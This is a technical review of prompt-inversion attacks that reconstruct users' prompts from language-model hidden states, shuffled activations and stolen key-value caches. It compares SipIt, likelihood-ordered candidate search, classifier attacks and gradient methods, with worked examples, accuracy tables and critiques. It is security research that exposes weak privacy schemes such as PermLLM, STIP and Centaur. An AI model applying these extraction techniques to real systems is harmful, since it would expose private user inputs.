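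### What one wrong acceptance does

The proof also shows that the procedure is fragile, because each step relies on a correct prefix. In the toy example, the margin for the empty prefix is 2.24. If the attacker sets the tolerance to 2.5, c passes at position 1 and becomes the prefix. The attacker then uses the third row of the table, where no entry equals the observed (0, 3) but a is close enough to pass. The attacker therefore recovers "c a", which is wrong at both positions.

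The same thing happens in a real model. After a wrong token at position t, every prompt the attacker tries differs from the true one, so by the injectivity theorem none of them reproduces the observed hidden state at t + 1 or any later position. With a strict tolerance, the attacker would try the whole vocabulary without finding a match. This takes a lot of computation, but it reveals the mistake, and the attacker could go back and try another candidate at an earlier position. The pseudocode for SipIt doesn't include this backtracking. If no candidate passes, it adds nothing and moves to the next row with a prefix one token too short. The theorem excludes this case under its assumptions, but working software has to handle it.

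The attacker can handle a wrong prefix better by running all |V| candidates and taking the nearest one, without applying a tolerance. In the toy example, the nearest entry to (0, 3) in the third row is (1, 4), which belongs to b, so the second token would be right even though the first was wrong.

Real models may behave similarly in their early layers. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* measured the distance between the hidden states of the dog and cat sentences after the first layer of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2. The distance was much larger at the word that differed than at the four words after it. So a wrong "cat" in the prefix would shift the later candidates only a little, and the right tokens would probably still be the nearest, though a strict tolerance would reject them. But taking the nearest candidate always requires |V| checks per position,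 because the attacker has to try every token to find the nearest.

### Random order and the model's own predictions

Checking candidates in random order needs no information beyond what the check itself requires. On average, it finds the right token after trying about half the vocabulary, or about 25,000 checks per token for GPT-2. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, 90 of them meaningful sentences and 10 random token sequences. It recovered every token, as the proof predicts, but took an average of 65 minutes per prompt. SipIt, which uses the same check but orders candidates by gradient, also recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.

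A language model's next-token predictions are an obvious way to order the candidates. If the prefix is "The nurse moved the", words like "patient" should be checked before most of the vocabulary. Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) based an attack on this idea in *Hidden No More*, which they presented at the ICML machine-learning conference three months before SipIt appeared. They had described the attack earlier in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*.

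At each position, a "proposal model" ranks the vocabulary by how likely each token is to come next. In the experiments this was the same model that had produced the hidden states, so the attacker needed nothing extra. The attack checks the candidates in order and accepts the first whose L1 distance (the sum of the absolute differences between coordinates) is below a threshold. If no token in the vocabulary meets the threshold, the attack takes the nearest one.

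Thomas and colleagues report that this ordering reduced the average number of candidates per position from half the vocabulary to about 100, a speed-up they put at more than 1,000-fold. That matches Gemma-2's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, but for Llama-3.1, which has about 128,000, the same reduction would be about 640-fold. Together with a form of key-value caching, the ordering cut the time for a 50-token prompt from many hours to about two minutes.

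The tests used Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with hidden states from six layers between the 1st and the 26th. For each layer, the researchers tuned the threshold on 50 prompts and then attacked 1,000 others, each up to 50 tokens long. The prompts came from educational web pages collected after the models' training data, so the proposal model couldn't have memorised them. Exact match was 100% at all six layers of Gemma and at the first four of Llama, 99.9% at Llama's layer 21 and 99.7% at its layer 26. A few tests with prompts over 200 tokens gave similar results.

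In the rare failures, the search accepted a wrong token. This happened mostly at unexpected newlines and hyphens, or at accidental repetitions such as "the price price was high". In these places the right token is far down the candidate list, and a wrong one sometimes passes the threshold before the right one is checked. The right token was usually a closer match, so searching the full vocabulary and taking the closest match would usually have avoided the error.

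The same weakness should matter more for passwords, serial numbers and other text that a language model predicts badly. The average of 100 candidates is for ordinary prose. On less predictable text, the enumeration would still reach the right token, but only after many more checks, each with some chance of accepting a wrong token.

The attack's published algorithm stops checking candidates as soon as one falls below the threshold, and it goes through the whole vocabulary only when none does. Nikolaou and colleagues are therefore incorrect when they write that the attack "must score all vocabulary tokens before committing" to a choice. The misreading may come from the attack paper's informal introduction, which begins with a simpler version that runs every token at every position.

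Nikolaou and colleagues are right that the earlier paper gives no formal guarantee of exactness. It states the same linear complexity, of order T|V|, but assumes that hidden states don't collide and supports this assumption with experiments. It warns that if M candidates passed at each position on average, the number of possible prompts would grow like $M^T$. With two matches at each of 50 positions, there would be about $10^{15}$ prompts, but most wrong branches should end before the last position, when no candidate matches the next row.

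The two attacks are therefore more similar than the SipIt paper suggests. Both recover tokens from left to right, checking candidates at each position until one matches. The induction proof also covers the earlier attack, provided that attack's threshold is below the margin, because the proposal model only sets the order in which candidates are checked. SipIt uses gradients to set that order, and its paper adds a proof, which the earlier work lacked, that collisions almost surely don't occur.

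### Hidden states in shuffled order

Thomas and colleagues developed their attack to test privacy schemes that shuffle hidden states. Cryptographic protocols can let a server run a model without seeing the prompt, but as Pal, Choi and colleagues explain in *Breaking Permutation Security in LLM Inference*, they are still too slow for modern models. Faster schemes replace some of the cryptography by showing the server the actual values in a random order. Their designers argued that there are too many possible orders for anyone to find the right one. Shuffling the $d$ numbers within each of $T$ hidden states, and then the $T$ positions, gives $T!\,(d!)^T$ possibilities.

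When only the positions are shuffled, the attacker can recover the tokens without first restoring the order, because one row still depends only on the first token, another on the first two, and so on. The attacker runs every one-token prompt and compares each result with all the rows to find the match. The attacker then removes that row and looks for the second token among the rest. The shuffling hardly increases the number of model runs, since the attacker can compare one candidate's hidden state with every remaining row.

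When the numbers within a hidden state have been shuffled, the attacker sorts both that vector and the candidate's before comparing them. For example, (3, 1, 2) and (2, 3, 1) both become (1, 2, 3). Sorting discards which coordinate each number belongs to, so the attack works only if the hidden states of different tokens still differ after sorting. They nearly always do, because each vector contains thousands of numbers.

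Thomas and colleagues recovered nearly all prompts when only the positions were shuffled. With both kinds of shuffling, exact match was 99.0% to 99.9% for Gemma and 97.6% to 98.9% for Llama, depending on the layer. Adding a small amount of random noise to the combined shuffling made it much less vulnerable. They have no attack for the case where any number can move anywhere in the T by d matrix.

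These results undermine three published schemes: PermLLM, STIP and Centaur. In the last two, the server has only shuffled weights and no embedding table, but it can still run candidates without the original weights because shuffled weights work on shuffled inputs. If the model ties its embeddings to the output table, as many do, the server already has them in shuffled form. Otherwise, it could collect embeddings by observing many requests.

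STIP and Centaur also use a measure called distance correlation to argue that a shuffled hidden state reveals less about the input than a single number computed from it at random, and they assume that a single number is safe. Thomas and colleagues reply that a single number might be enough to identify the token, because an attacker who knows the prefix only has to tell |V| candidates apart, and two different hidden states will usually give different numbers. They didn't test this, and rounding errors could make it difficult in practice because the numbers for 128,000 candidates would be close together.

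### Matching against a key-value cache

An attacker who steals a key-value cache can sometimes avoid trial and error by inverting the value matrix to recover $x_t$, the vector that entered the attention step. At the first layer, $x_t$ is the normalised embedding of one token, so the attacker can compare it with a list of |V| known vectors. At later layers, attention has already mixed information from the prefix into $x_t$, so no fixed list exists.

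Luo and colleagues measured recovery with ROUGE-L, a score between 0 and 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. For LLaMA-7B, inversion scored 1.000 at the first layer and 0.036 at the middle layer.

Neither Llama-3.1-8B nor Llama-3.2-1B has a square value matrix. Inversion failed at the first layer of the larger model, as expected, but succeeded on the smaller one. Luo and colleagues attribute the success to the high rank of the smaller model's value matrix relative to its hidden dimension. That explanation is doubtful, because in both models the value vectors have a quarter as many dimensions as the hidden states.

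An attacker can recover tokens from the first layer by lookup, without an inverse. Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When Shuffling Fails*, compute the first-layer value vector of every token in advance and look up the stolen vectors in that list.

For all other layers, Luo and colleagues check candidates one token at a time from left to right, comparing keys and values instead of hidden states. They call this a collision attack, and it needs the model's weights and the cache of a single layer. Like Thomas and colleagues, they order the candidates by the model's predictions.

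They use a different acceptance rule, which processes candidates in batches of 256 and accepts a token if its distance is more than three standard deviations below the batch mean. The rule relies on the distances of wrong tokens roughly following a bell curve, with the true token's distance far below it. It requires no tuning, but about 0.13% of wrong tokens pass by chance, so in a batch of 256 wrong tokens, the chance that at least one passes is about 29%.

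Luo and colleagues give the probability of success when the true token is in place r on the list:

$$P(\text{success} \mid r) = P(d_{\text{other}} > \tau)^{\,r-1} \; P(d_{\text{target}} < \tau)$$

Here τ is the threshold, and $d_{\text{other}}$ and $d_{\text{target}}$ are the distances of a wrong token and the true one. If the true token is 64th in line, the search recovers it only if all 63 tokens before it fail the test, which happens 92% of the time. The chance of recovering 20 such tokens in a row is 18%.

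In an improved version, the attacker sets τ by running known text through the model, measuring both kinds of distance, and choosing the threshold that makes success most likely. The ROUGE-L scores below are from 1,000 real chat messages.

| Model | Method | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Matrix inversion | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.062 |
| LLaMA-7B | Candidates, three-deviation rule | 0.500 | 0.562 | 0.436 |
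| LLaMA-7B | Candidates, calibrated threshold | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Matrix inversion | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Candidates, three-deviation rule | 0.825 | 0.443 | 0.564 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Candidates, calibrated threshold | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

Both candidate methods use the same ordering and cached vectors, so the acceptance rule alone accounts for the difference between their scores. Luo and colleagues don't report exact match. A ROUGE-L score of 1.000 implies nearly perfect recovery, but the recovered text can still differ from the original in punctuation or spacing.

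Discarding unlikely candidates also saves time. Searching only the most probable eighth of the vocabulary kept 96.1% of the recovery quality on Llama-3.2-1B and cut the average time from 5.06 to 2.17 seconds. But the correctness proof no longer applies, because it requires enumerating the whole vocabulary. If the true token is outside that eighth, the search cannot find it.

The attacker's weights don't have to match the target's perfectly, but they must be closely related. Luo and colleagues used the public weights of Llama-3.1-8B to attack a version that DeepSeek had trained further. With the calibrated threshold, ROUGE-L was 0.868 at the first layer, 0.122 at the middle layer and 0.479 at the last. Using LLaMA-7B to attack LLaMA-2-7B, a separately trained model with the same design, failed completely.

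### Classifying hidden states without the prefix

*Prompt Inference Attack* avoids error propagation by ignoring the prefix. It starts from the observation that a hidden state depends mostly on the token at its own position:

$$h_t = g(s_t) + \text{a small shift that depends on } s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}$$

The hidden states of "the" in thousands of different sentences form one cluster, and those of "and" form another. An attacker can collect examples for each token and train a classifier to recognise the clusters. The classifier processes each hidden state separately, so a mistake at one position doesn't affect the next.

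The attacker doesn't need the weights of the layers that other participants run. They only need to take part in a system that splits the model across several machines, submit text, and see the hidden states that come back. About 200 examples of each token are enough to train a good classifier. Token accuracy was above 90% when the training text resembled the target prompts.

Accuracy falls when the target prompts contain tokens missing from the classifier's training data. At layer 32 of GPT-2, a classifier trained on Wikipedia text scored 98% on similar text but 61% on a set of questions and answers, where about a quarter of the tokens were new. Accuracy returned to above 90% with artificial examples, made by placing each missing token after random sequences of other tokens and submitting the result.

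In a third version of the attack, the attacker has no sample text and can submit only a limited number of tokens. In the hardest case, the attacker sees each token in the vocabulary once and has to assign every hidden state to the nearest example. On GPT-2, the accuracy of this method fell from 77% at layer 2 to 45% at layer 10 and 11% at layer 30, because the clusters overlap more in deeper layers. The full attack trains a classifier on the most confident assignments, then uses a language model to fill the remaining gaps. Its accuracy was above 50% in most tests.

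None of these versions is exact. Even at 98% token accuracy, only two thirds of 20-token prompts would be fully correct if errors were independent. The classifier has no equivalent of the candidate check, so the attacker can't tell which tokens are wrong.

An attacker could combine the two approaches by checking candidate tokens in the order a classifier ranks them. At layer 2, the true token was among the ten nearest examples 90% of the time, so the attacker would usually need no more than ten tries. At layer 30, it was among them only 21% of the time. The attacker might not need the model's weights, because they could also evaluate the one-step map by submitting the known prefix with a candidate token and observing the resulting hidden state.

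## Using gradients to find each token

SipIt picks its next candidate by calculating how the input at position t would have to change to bring the hidden state closer to the observed one. It then checks the untried token whose embedding is nearest to the changed input. The calculation uses only the model's weights, the recovered prefix and the observed hidden state, so it doesn't depend on the text being predictable, and the attacker needs no sample hidden states.

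### From a gradient to a candidate

The attacker runs the known prefix π through the model as usual but puts a proxy embedding e at position t. The result after layer l is a hidden state $F_\pi(e)$, which extends the one-step map from real tokens to every vector of d numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues measure the error as half the squared distance to the observed hidden state:

$$\mathcal{L}(e)=\tfrac12\,\lVert F_\pi(e)-\hat{h}_t\rVert_2^2,\qquad \nabla_e\mathcal{L}(e)=J(e)^{\top}\big(F_\pi(e)-\hat{h}_t\big)$$

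$J(e)$ is the Jacobian, a d by d matrix of the rates at which each coordinate of the hidden state changes with each coordinate of e. Multiplying the hidden-state error by the transpose of $J(e)$ gives a direction in the input space. Ordinary training software computes this product in one backward pass through the layers, without building the matrix. The factor of ½ cancels the 2 from differentiating the square.

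Each round of the search then has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient at the current proxy.
2. Move the proxy against the gradient, $e \leftarrow e - \gamma\,\nabla_e\mathcal{L}(e)$, where γ is the step size.
3. Rank the untried tokens by the distance from their embeddings to the new proxy.
4. Check the nearest one. If it passes, add it to the prefix and go on to the next position. If it fails, rule it out and start another round from the current proxy.

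The check runs the candidate's own embedding through the model, so the proxy affects only the order in which candidates are tried, and the correctness proof still applies.

The ordering saves time because tokens with similar embeddings tend to produce similar hidden states. As the proxy's hidden state approaches the observed one, the proxy usually approaches the true token's embedding. But it can settle on a vector that reproduces the observed hidden state but isn't any token's embedding, or get stuck where no small move brings the hidden states closer. In either case the gradient is close to zero and the proxy stops moving, so the search tries the tokens around that point, nearest first.

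### A worked example

In a small example, the vocabulary has five tokens with two-number embeddings, and the model only doubles the first coordinate. The true token is b, so the observed hidden state is (0, 1).

| Token | Embedding | Hidden state | Distance from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | 2.24 |
| b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| b′ | (0, 0.95) | (0, 0.95) | 0.05 |
| c | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 2.24 |
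| d | (0, −1) | (0, −1) | 2.00 |

For a proxy $e = (x, y)$, the loss is $\tfrac12\left(4x^2 + (y-1)^2\right)$ and the gradient is $(4x,\; y-1)$. The search starts at a, with a step size of 0.25 and a tolerance of 0.01.

At (1, 0) the gradient is (4, −1), so the first step moves the proxy to (1 − 1, 0 + 0.25) = (0, 0.25). The nearest embedding is b′, at a distance of 0.70, and b is slightly further at 0.75. SipIt checks b′, whose hidden state is 0.05 from the observed one. This is more than the tolerance, so b′ fails.

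At (0, 0.25) the gradient is (0, −0.75), and the second step moves the proxy to (0, 0.4375). The nearest embedding is still b′, but SipIt has ruled it out. The next nearest is b, which reproduces the observed hidden state exactly, so it passes.

A method that chose the nearest token after the first step would have wrongly chosen b′. It would need to wait 13 steps to choose b, because the proxy's second coordinate after k steps is $1 - 0.75^k$, and b becomes the nearest token only when that coordinate exceeds 0.975. SipIt needs only two steps because it rules out each token that fails the check, so the proxy only has to get closer to b than to any other untried token.

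### Clipping and resets

Nikolaou and colleagues add two adjustments to keep the proxy under control. The first is gradient clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than 1 to length 1 and keeps its direction. Without clipping, a step taken where the model's output changes steeply could move the proxy far from every real embedding.

Clipping can also make the search check a few more tokens. In the example, the first gradient has length 4.12, so clipping shortens it to (0.97, −0.24) and the proxy moves only to (0.76, 0.06). The nearest token is now a, and the search checks a, b′ and b in that order.

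The other adjustment is a reset after every 50 candidates, when SipIt moves the proxy to the embedding of the nearest token it hasn't tried. By then the proxy may have drifted into a region with no matching token nearby, and the reset restarts the search from the embedding of a token that could still be the answer. Like the gradients, both adjustments affect only the order in which SipIt tries candidates.

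### The test on GPT-2 Small

Nikolaou and colleagues tested SipIt, random order and an adaptation of HardPrompts on 20-token GPT-2 prompts. Wen, Jain and colleagues introduced HardPrompts in *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) to find text prompts by gradient search.

| Method | Accuracy | Mean time per prompt | Reported spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| SipIt | 100% | 28 s | ± 36 s |
| Random order | 100% | 3,890 s | ± 691 s |
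| Adapted HardPrompts | 0% | 6,133 s | ± 105 s |

The comparison between SipIt and random order is the more informative, because only the ordering differs. Gradients made the search about 139 times faster, which is closer to two orders of magnitude than to the "several" the paper claims.

The timings also allow a rough estimate of how many candidates SipIt tried for each token. Trying tokens in random order took 194 seconds per token for an average of about 25,000 checks, or 8 milliseconds per check. HardPrompts took about 24 milliseconds per gradient step. If one round of SipIt takes about as long as a gradient step plus a check, or 32 milliseconds, its 1.4 seconds per token would be enough time to try 40 to 50 of the 50,257 candidates.

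The spread of SipIt's times is larger than their mean, so the times must be very uneven. SipIt finished most prompts in well under a minute but took much longer on a few, presumably because the proxy got stuck on some of their tokens.

Random order is a weak baseline, however. The test didn't include Thomas and colleagues' method of ordering candidate tokens by a language model's predictions, which tried about 100 candidates per position and needs no backward passes. That method might be as fast as SipIt on ordinary prose. Gradients should have a clearer advantage on text that a language model predicts badly, such as the ten random token sequences in this test.

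### HardPrompts as a baseline

Wen and colleagues designed HardPrompts for a different purpose, to find a short piece of text that makes an image generator produce pictures similar to a given one. The method uses CLIP, a pair of networks that map pictures and text into the same vector space, and minimises one minus the cosine similarity between the text and picture vectors.

The algorithm keeps a continuous vector for each position of the prompt. At each step, it finds the token embedding nearest to each vector, computes the gradient at those embeddings, and applies that gradient to the continuous vectors. After the last step, it converts each vector to its nearest token and returns the result without checking it.

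Earlier methods moved the vectors onto real embeddings after every step and continued from there, so they could get stuck. Keeping the continuous vectors avoids this. In the five-token example, an earlier method would reach b′, at (0, 0.95), after one step. The next step would move it only to (0, 0.9625), where b′ is still the nearest token, so it would stay at b′. HardPrompts computes the same small gradient at b′ but adds it to the continuous vector, which is still at (0, 0.25). Each step then adds 0.0125 to the second coordinate, and b becomes the nearest token after 60 steps. Wen and colleagues took the idea from research on training networks whose weights can have only a few values.

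Wen and colleagues searched for eight-token prompts using 3,000 steps in their main experiments with pictures. The prompts they found mixed real words with gibberish and sometimes emojis, but the pictures generated from them resembled the originals. Many different prompts could succeed at this task, whereas exact recovery has one right answer.

Nikolaou and colleagues replaced the CLIP loss with SipIt's squared distance and set the number of steps to a quarter of T|V|. For 20 tokens, that is about 251,000 steps, 84 times as many as in the picture experiments, so a lack of computing time can't explain the failure.

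The step sizes are a more likely weakness. Nikolaou and colleagues copied them from SipIt to keep the comparison fair, but they may not suit both methods equally well. SipIt uses plain gradient descent and can tolerate a poor step size, because each failed check removes a token and forces the search to move on. HardPrompts has no such mechanism. Wen and colleagues had used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.1 for HardPrompts, and the SipIt paper doesn't mention tuning HardPrompts for the new task.

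An accuracy of 0.00 is also surprisingly low. The hidden state at position 1 depends on only one token, so a working gradient search should recover at least some first tokens by luck. Song and Raghunathan had recovered half or more of the words in short texts from a single vector per text, using a gradient search without a check. The adaptation had a vector for every position, so its score suggests that it was badly tuned or unsuited to the task.

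The comparison also varies several things at once. HardPrompts, as originally designed, optimises all positions together, doesn't rule out failed tokens and never checks its answer. The paper's short description doesn't make clear whether the adapted version worked from left to right. A fairer baseline would have run HardPrompts one position at a time with its own tuned settings. The test shows that HardPrompts can't recover prompts exactly with settings borrowed from SipIt, but it is only weak evidence against unchecked gradient search in general.

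### Committing to a token once

Słowikowski and Majewski ran a closer test of what happens when the search and the choice of token are separate. Their proxy moves freely for hundreds of steps, and the method considers real tokens only after it stops. This is much slower than SipIt, but it let them observe how the search behaves. At each position, the method works as follows:

1. Start the proxy at zero or at a random token's embedding.
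2. Take up to K steps to reduce the mean squared difference between the proxy's hidden state and the observed one, stopping early if it falls below $10^{-4}$.
3. Find the C tokens with embeddings nearest to the final proxy, measured by L1 distance.
4. Check them in order of distance and accept the first that passes.
5. If none passes, accept the nearest one anyway.

The steps use Adam. With a constant learning rate and no clipping, the loss often jumped early in the search and the proxy went off course. Słowikowski and Majewski fixed this by clipping gradients to length 1 and lowering the learning rate from 0.05 along a cosine curve.

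They tested the method on the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Most of the prompts were the first ten tokens of documents from C4, a large collection of web text. The others were Wikipedia sentences, cut to at most ten tokens. They defined three settings called Fast, Baseline and High-accuracy.

| Setting | Steps K | Candidates C | Text | Prompts | Exact match | Mean similarity | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
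| Fast | 600 | 100 | C4 | 100 | 35.0% | 0.800 | 9.7 |
| Fast | 600 | 100 | Wikipedia | 100 | 10.0% | 0.711 | 11.1 |
| Baseline | 1,000 | 2,000 | C4 | 450 | 66.9% | 0.918 | 15.4 |
| High-accuracy | 2,000 | 10,000 | C4 | 200 | 97.5% | 0.994 | 27.5 |

The method can't guarantee exact recovery because it checks only part of the vocabulary. Baseline checks at most 4% of GPT-2's tokens at each position, and High-accuracy checks at most 20%. If the true token isn't among those checked, the method falls back on the nearest candidate, which has already failed the check. When the prefix is correct and the arithmetic is accurate, this fallback is therefore always a wrong token. Checking the rest of the vocabulary instead would restore the guarantee, but the search would take a long time for some tokens.

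After one error, the prefix is wrong, so the true tokens at later positions usually fail the check too, and the method falls back on the nearest candidate. Some of these guesses are still right, which helps explain why similarity stays high when exact match is low.

### More steps or more candidates

Exact match rises from 66.9% with Baseline to 97.5% with High-accuracy, which uses more candidates and twice as many steps. The extra steps alone seem to account for over half of this improvement, although Słowikowski and Majewski attribute it to the larger number of candidates. In a separate experiment with C fixed at 2,000, they found that exact match rose from about 14% at 250 steps to 84% at 2,000 steps, though the two experiments used different numbers of prompts.

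Słowikowski and Majewski base their case for more candidates on rank trajectories, which track how many tokens have embeddings closer to the proxy than the true token's at each step of the search. In a run of 2,000 steps on 50 prompts, the true token's median rank reached the top of the list well before step 300 for the 443 tokens that the method got right, but never came close to the top for the 26 that it got wrong. They conclude that extra steps can't help with such failures and that only a longer list of candidates can.

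This conclusion has a selection problem. The 26 tokens are the ones that were still wrong after 2,000 steps, so their trajectories don't show what happens to tokens that are wrong after 600 or 1,000 steps. The results with C fixed suggest that more steps would fix many of those tokens. The learning rate also falls faster in a shorter run, so the first 600 steps of a long run aren't the same as a run with the Fast setting.

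Słowikowski and Majewski also looked at the first wrong token in each prompt and found that the true token was usually near the top of the candidate list. They see this as another reason to check more candidates. But with 2,000 candidates, the search would already have tested and accepted a true token near the top, unless it accepted a wrong token first. Checking more candidates would help only if "near the top" means a few thousand places down. If the search is accepting wrong tokens, it needs a stricter tolerance.

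The trajectories show that much of the computation is unnecessary. The true token is often the nearest one by step 300, but the search continues until the loss falls below $10^{-4}$ or the steps run out. In the five-token example, plain gradient descent needs 15 steps to bring the loss that low, while SipIt's check accepts b after two. The average time per token rose nearly in proportion to K, so a large share of the tokens must have used all their steps. Checking the nearest token every 50 steps or so would probably have ended many of these searches early. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest such occasional checks as future work.

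### Which tokens fail

In the Baseline run, the method got 542 tokens wrong, and 417 of them (77%) begin with a space. GPT-2's tokenizer attaches the space before a word to the word, so " and" is a different token from "and". Unlike common words such as "the", names, technical terms and digits rarely failed.

Słowikowski and Majewski argue that this happens because common function words lie in a crowded region where many embeddings point in almost the same direction, so a tiny error in the proxy can make a neighbour the nearest token. Rarer words have more space around them. The tokens b and b′ in the example show the same effect on a small scale.

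The failure counts are weak evidence that some kinds of token are harder to recover than others. Most tokens in English prose begin with a space, including nine of the ten in "The nurse moved the patient to ward six on Monday", so their 77% share of the failures may be no higher than their share of the text. Common words will also appear often in any list of failures simply because they occur often. The relevant figure is the failure rate, such as the fraction of occurrences of "the" that the method gets wrong, but the study doesn't report it.

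Most of the wrong tokens also result from earlier errors. An exact match rate of 66.9% means that about 149 of the 450 prompts contained an error. Each of those prompts had one first error, so the other 393 or so wrong tokens came after an earlier error in the same prompt. Those later errors aren't evidence of which tokens are hard to recover when the prefix is correct.

The crowding explanation fits these later errors better than the first ones, because in later errors the method usually takes the nearest token without a successful check. When the prefix is correct, a tiny error in the proxy might push the true token from first place to fifth, but the method checks 2,000 candidates and would still find it. It fails only if the proxy ends up closer to 2,000 other tokens than to the true one, or if a wrong token passes the check first. Słowikowski and Majewski suggest that flat regions of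 the loss could let the proxy settle far from the right embedding.

Exact match was 10% on Wikipedia and 35% on C4, a dataset of general web text. This gap is also hard to explain by function words, because if names and technical terms were the easiest tokens to recover, Wikipedia should have scored higher. Słowikowski and Majewski point to Wikipedia's less formulaic sentences and say that a controlled comparison is still needed. They also suggest that random passwords may be easier to recover than ordinary language, but they didn't test any.

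SipIt recovered every token in its own tests, including function words. Common words can therefore be recovered, and the failures come from this method's limits on the number of steps and candidates.

### Detecting errors without the original text

An attacker normally has no original text to compare with a recovery. Słowikowski and Majewski show that the hidden states can take its place. After choosing a token $\hat{s}_i$ at each position, they run it through the model and measure how far its hidden state is from the observed one. They then add up these errors over the prompt:

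$$D_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{1}{d}\,\big\lVert F_{\hat\pi_i}(\hat{s}_i) - \hat{h}_i \big\rVert_2^2$$

where $\hat\pi_i$ is the recovered prefix before position i. In a batch of 2,000 prompts, the total stayed around $10^{-11}$ for exact recoveries, which is about the size of rounding errors. In failed recoveries, it jumped at the first wrong token and kept rising. By the end of the prompt, the totals for exact and failed recoveries differed by about ten orders of magnitude.

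The attacker can therefore tell whether a recovery is exact and where the first error occurred. They could then go back to that position, check the rest of the vocabulary and continue from the corrected prefix, but the published method only records the error and carries on.

This signal depends only on the chosen tokens, not on the proxy. Słowikowski and Majewski nevertheless present it as an advantage of keeping the proxy continuous, and they argue that SipIt gives it up for speed. But SipIt computes the same distance whenever it checks a candidate, and it accepts a token only if the distance is small. An attacker with the model's weights could also check text recovered by any other method by running all of it through the model once and comparing the hidden states. The continuous search does add rank trajectories and loss curves, which are useful for research.

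### The comparison with SipIt's code

Słowikowski and Majewski also ran the code that Nikolaou and colleagues released, using the same graphics card for all methods and the first 100 of their C4 prompts. SipIt recovered every prompt and took 0.65 seconds per token. Baseline recovered 73% at 17.8 seconds per token, and High-accuracy recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds. This is useful support for SipIt because a different research group obtained the result on prompts of its own choosing.

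The two papers describe SipIt's search differently. Słowikowski and Majewski say the released code moves the proxy onto a real token at every step, rules that token out if it fails, and goes on to the next nearest. In the SipIt paper, the proxy stays continuous and moves onto a real embedding only once every 50 candidates. The descriptions would largely agree if Słowikowski and Majewski meant only that the code selects the nearest token for checking at every step. Reading the released code would settle the question, though it may differ from the version used for the SipIt paper's results.

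The guarantee is the same in either case, but the comparison means something different. Słowikowski and Majewski treat it as a comparison between a search that projects onto real tokens and one that stays continuous. If the SipIt paper's description is right, both searches are mostly continuous, and SipIt is faster mainly because it checks a token after every step.

They also attribute the difference in accuracy to how often each method checks, but that explains the difference in speed better. SipIt can search the whole vocabulary if necessary, while their method stops after 2,000 or 10,000 candidates and accepts one that failed the check.

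## Optimising all positions at once

SipIt adjusts one proxy embedding at a time, after recovering every token before it. Several other attacks put a proxy at every position, adjust them all together, and choose the tokens afterwards. If $\hat w_t$ is the proxy at position t, the attacker minimises the total error over the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t(\hat w_1,\dots,\hat w_t)-\hat h_t\rVert_2^2$$

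Each forward and backward pass updates all T proxies, so the positions don't have to be solved in order. But every loss term after the first depends on several unknown vectors. At the start of a search for "Look at the dog sitting on the floor", the hidden state at position 8 is wrong partly because the proxies at positions 1 to 7 are wrong, so its error is a poor guide to the eighth token.

### Softmax over the vocabulary

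The oldest method of this kind is Song and Raghunathan's relaxation, which gives each position a score for every token and feeds the model a weighted average of the embeddings. It worked fairly well on small sentence encoders but fails on large language models. Dong and colleagues tried it on the second layer of Llama-2-7B with 479 short prompts, and it recovered no correct tokens. The loss levelled off at about 0.01, and changing the learning rate didn't help. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), Qu, Zhou and colleagues measured a token accuracy of 0.4% after four layers of Llama-7B and zero after eight.

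Qu and colleagues blame vanishing gradients. Let $s_i$ be the softmax weight of token i, $E_i$ its embedding, $\hat v$ the weighted average, and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $\hat v$. At a temperature of 1, the gradient for the token's score is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i} = s_i\,(E_i-\hat v)\cdot g$$

If all 32,000 tokens in Llama-7B's vocabulary start with equal scores, every $s_i$ is 1/32,000, so each gradient is tiny. Qu and colleagues prove that if the embedding entries are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, then with high probability

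$$\sum_i \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}\right| \le 4\sigma \lVert g\rVert_2$$

For Llama-7B they take σ as 0.025 and find that the length of $g$ is usually at most 5. The sum is then at most 0.5, which is less than 0.00002 per token. Their measurements agree with this estimate and also show that $g$ itself doesn't vanish.

The formula implies a second problem for plain gradient descent. Suppose the softmax puts almost all its weight on "cat", which is the wrong token. The gradient for "cat" is then close to zero because $\hat v$ almost equals the embedding of "cat", and the gradient for "dog" is close to zero because the weight on "dog" is close to zero. The search therefore stays on "cat".

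Small gradients can't be the whole explanation, because Dong and colleagues used AdamW, which rescales each step by the typical size of recent gradients, and the method still failed. Another likely cause is that 32,000 scores describe a vector of only 4,096 numbers. Very different mixtures of tokens can give nearly the same vector, so the highest score may belong to the wrong token.

### Optimising the embeddings directly

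Dong and colleagues adjust the proxy embeddings directly instead of using scores. Their method for shallow layers, Embedding Recovery, starts every proxy at zero and runs for up to 50,000 steps to bring the hidden states the proxies produce close to the observed ones. It keeps the proxies from the step with the lowest loss and replaces each with the token whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it.

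The optimised proxies were often longer than real embeddings, which led to wrong tokens. Dong and colleagues therefore add an optional penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{inv}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{im}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\Big\lVert \overline{\phi(\hat W)} - \overline{\phi(E)} \Big\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{im}}$ is the hidden-state error, $\hat W$ is the matrix of proxies, φ is a neural network with random weights, and the bars denote averages over random batches of proxies and real embeddings. The penalty is small when many such networks give similar average outputs for the two groups. It constrains the proxies only as a group, so a single proxy can still lie far from every token embedding.

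For deeper layers they use Token Basis Selection, which writes the proxies as

$$\hat W = \alpha \arctan(ZB), \qquad \alpha = 5/\pi$$

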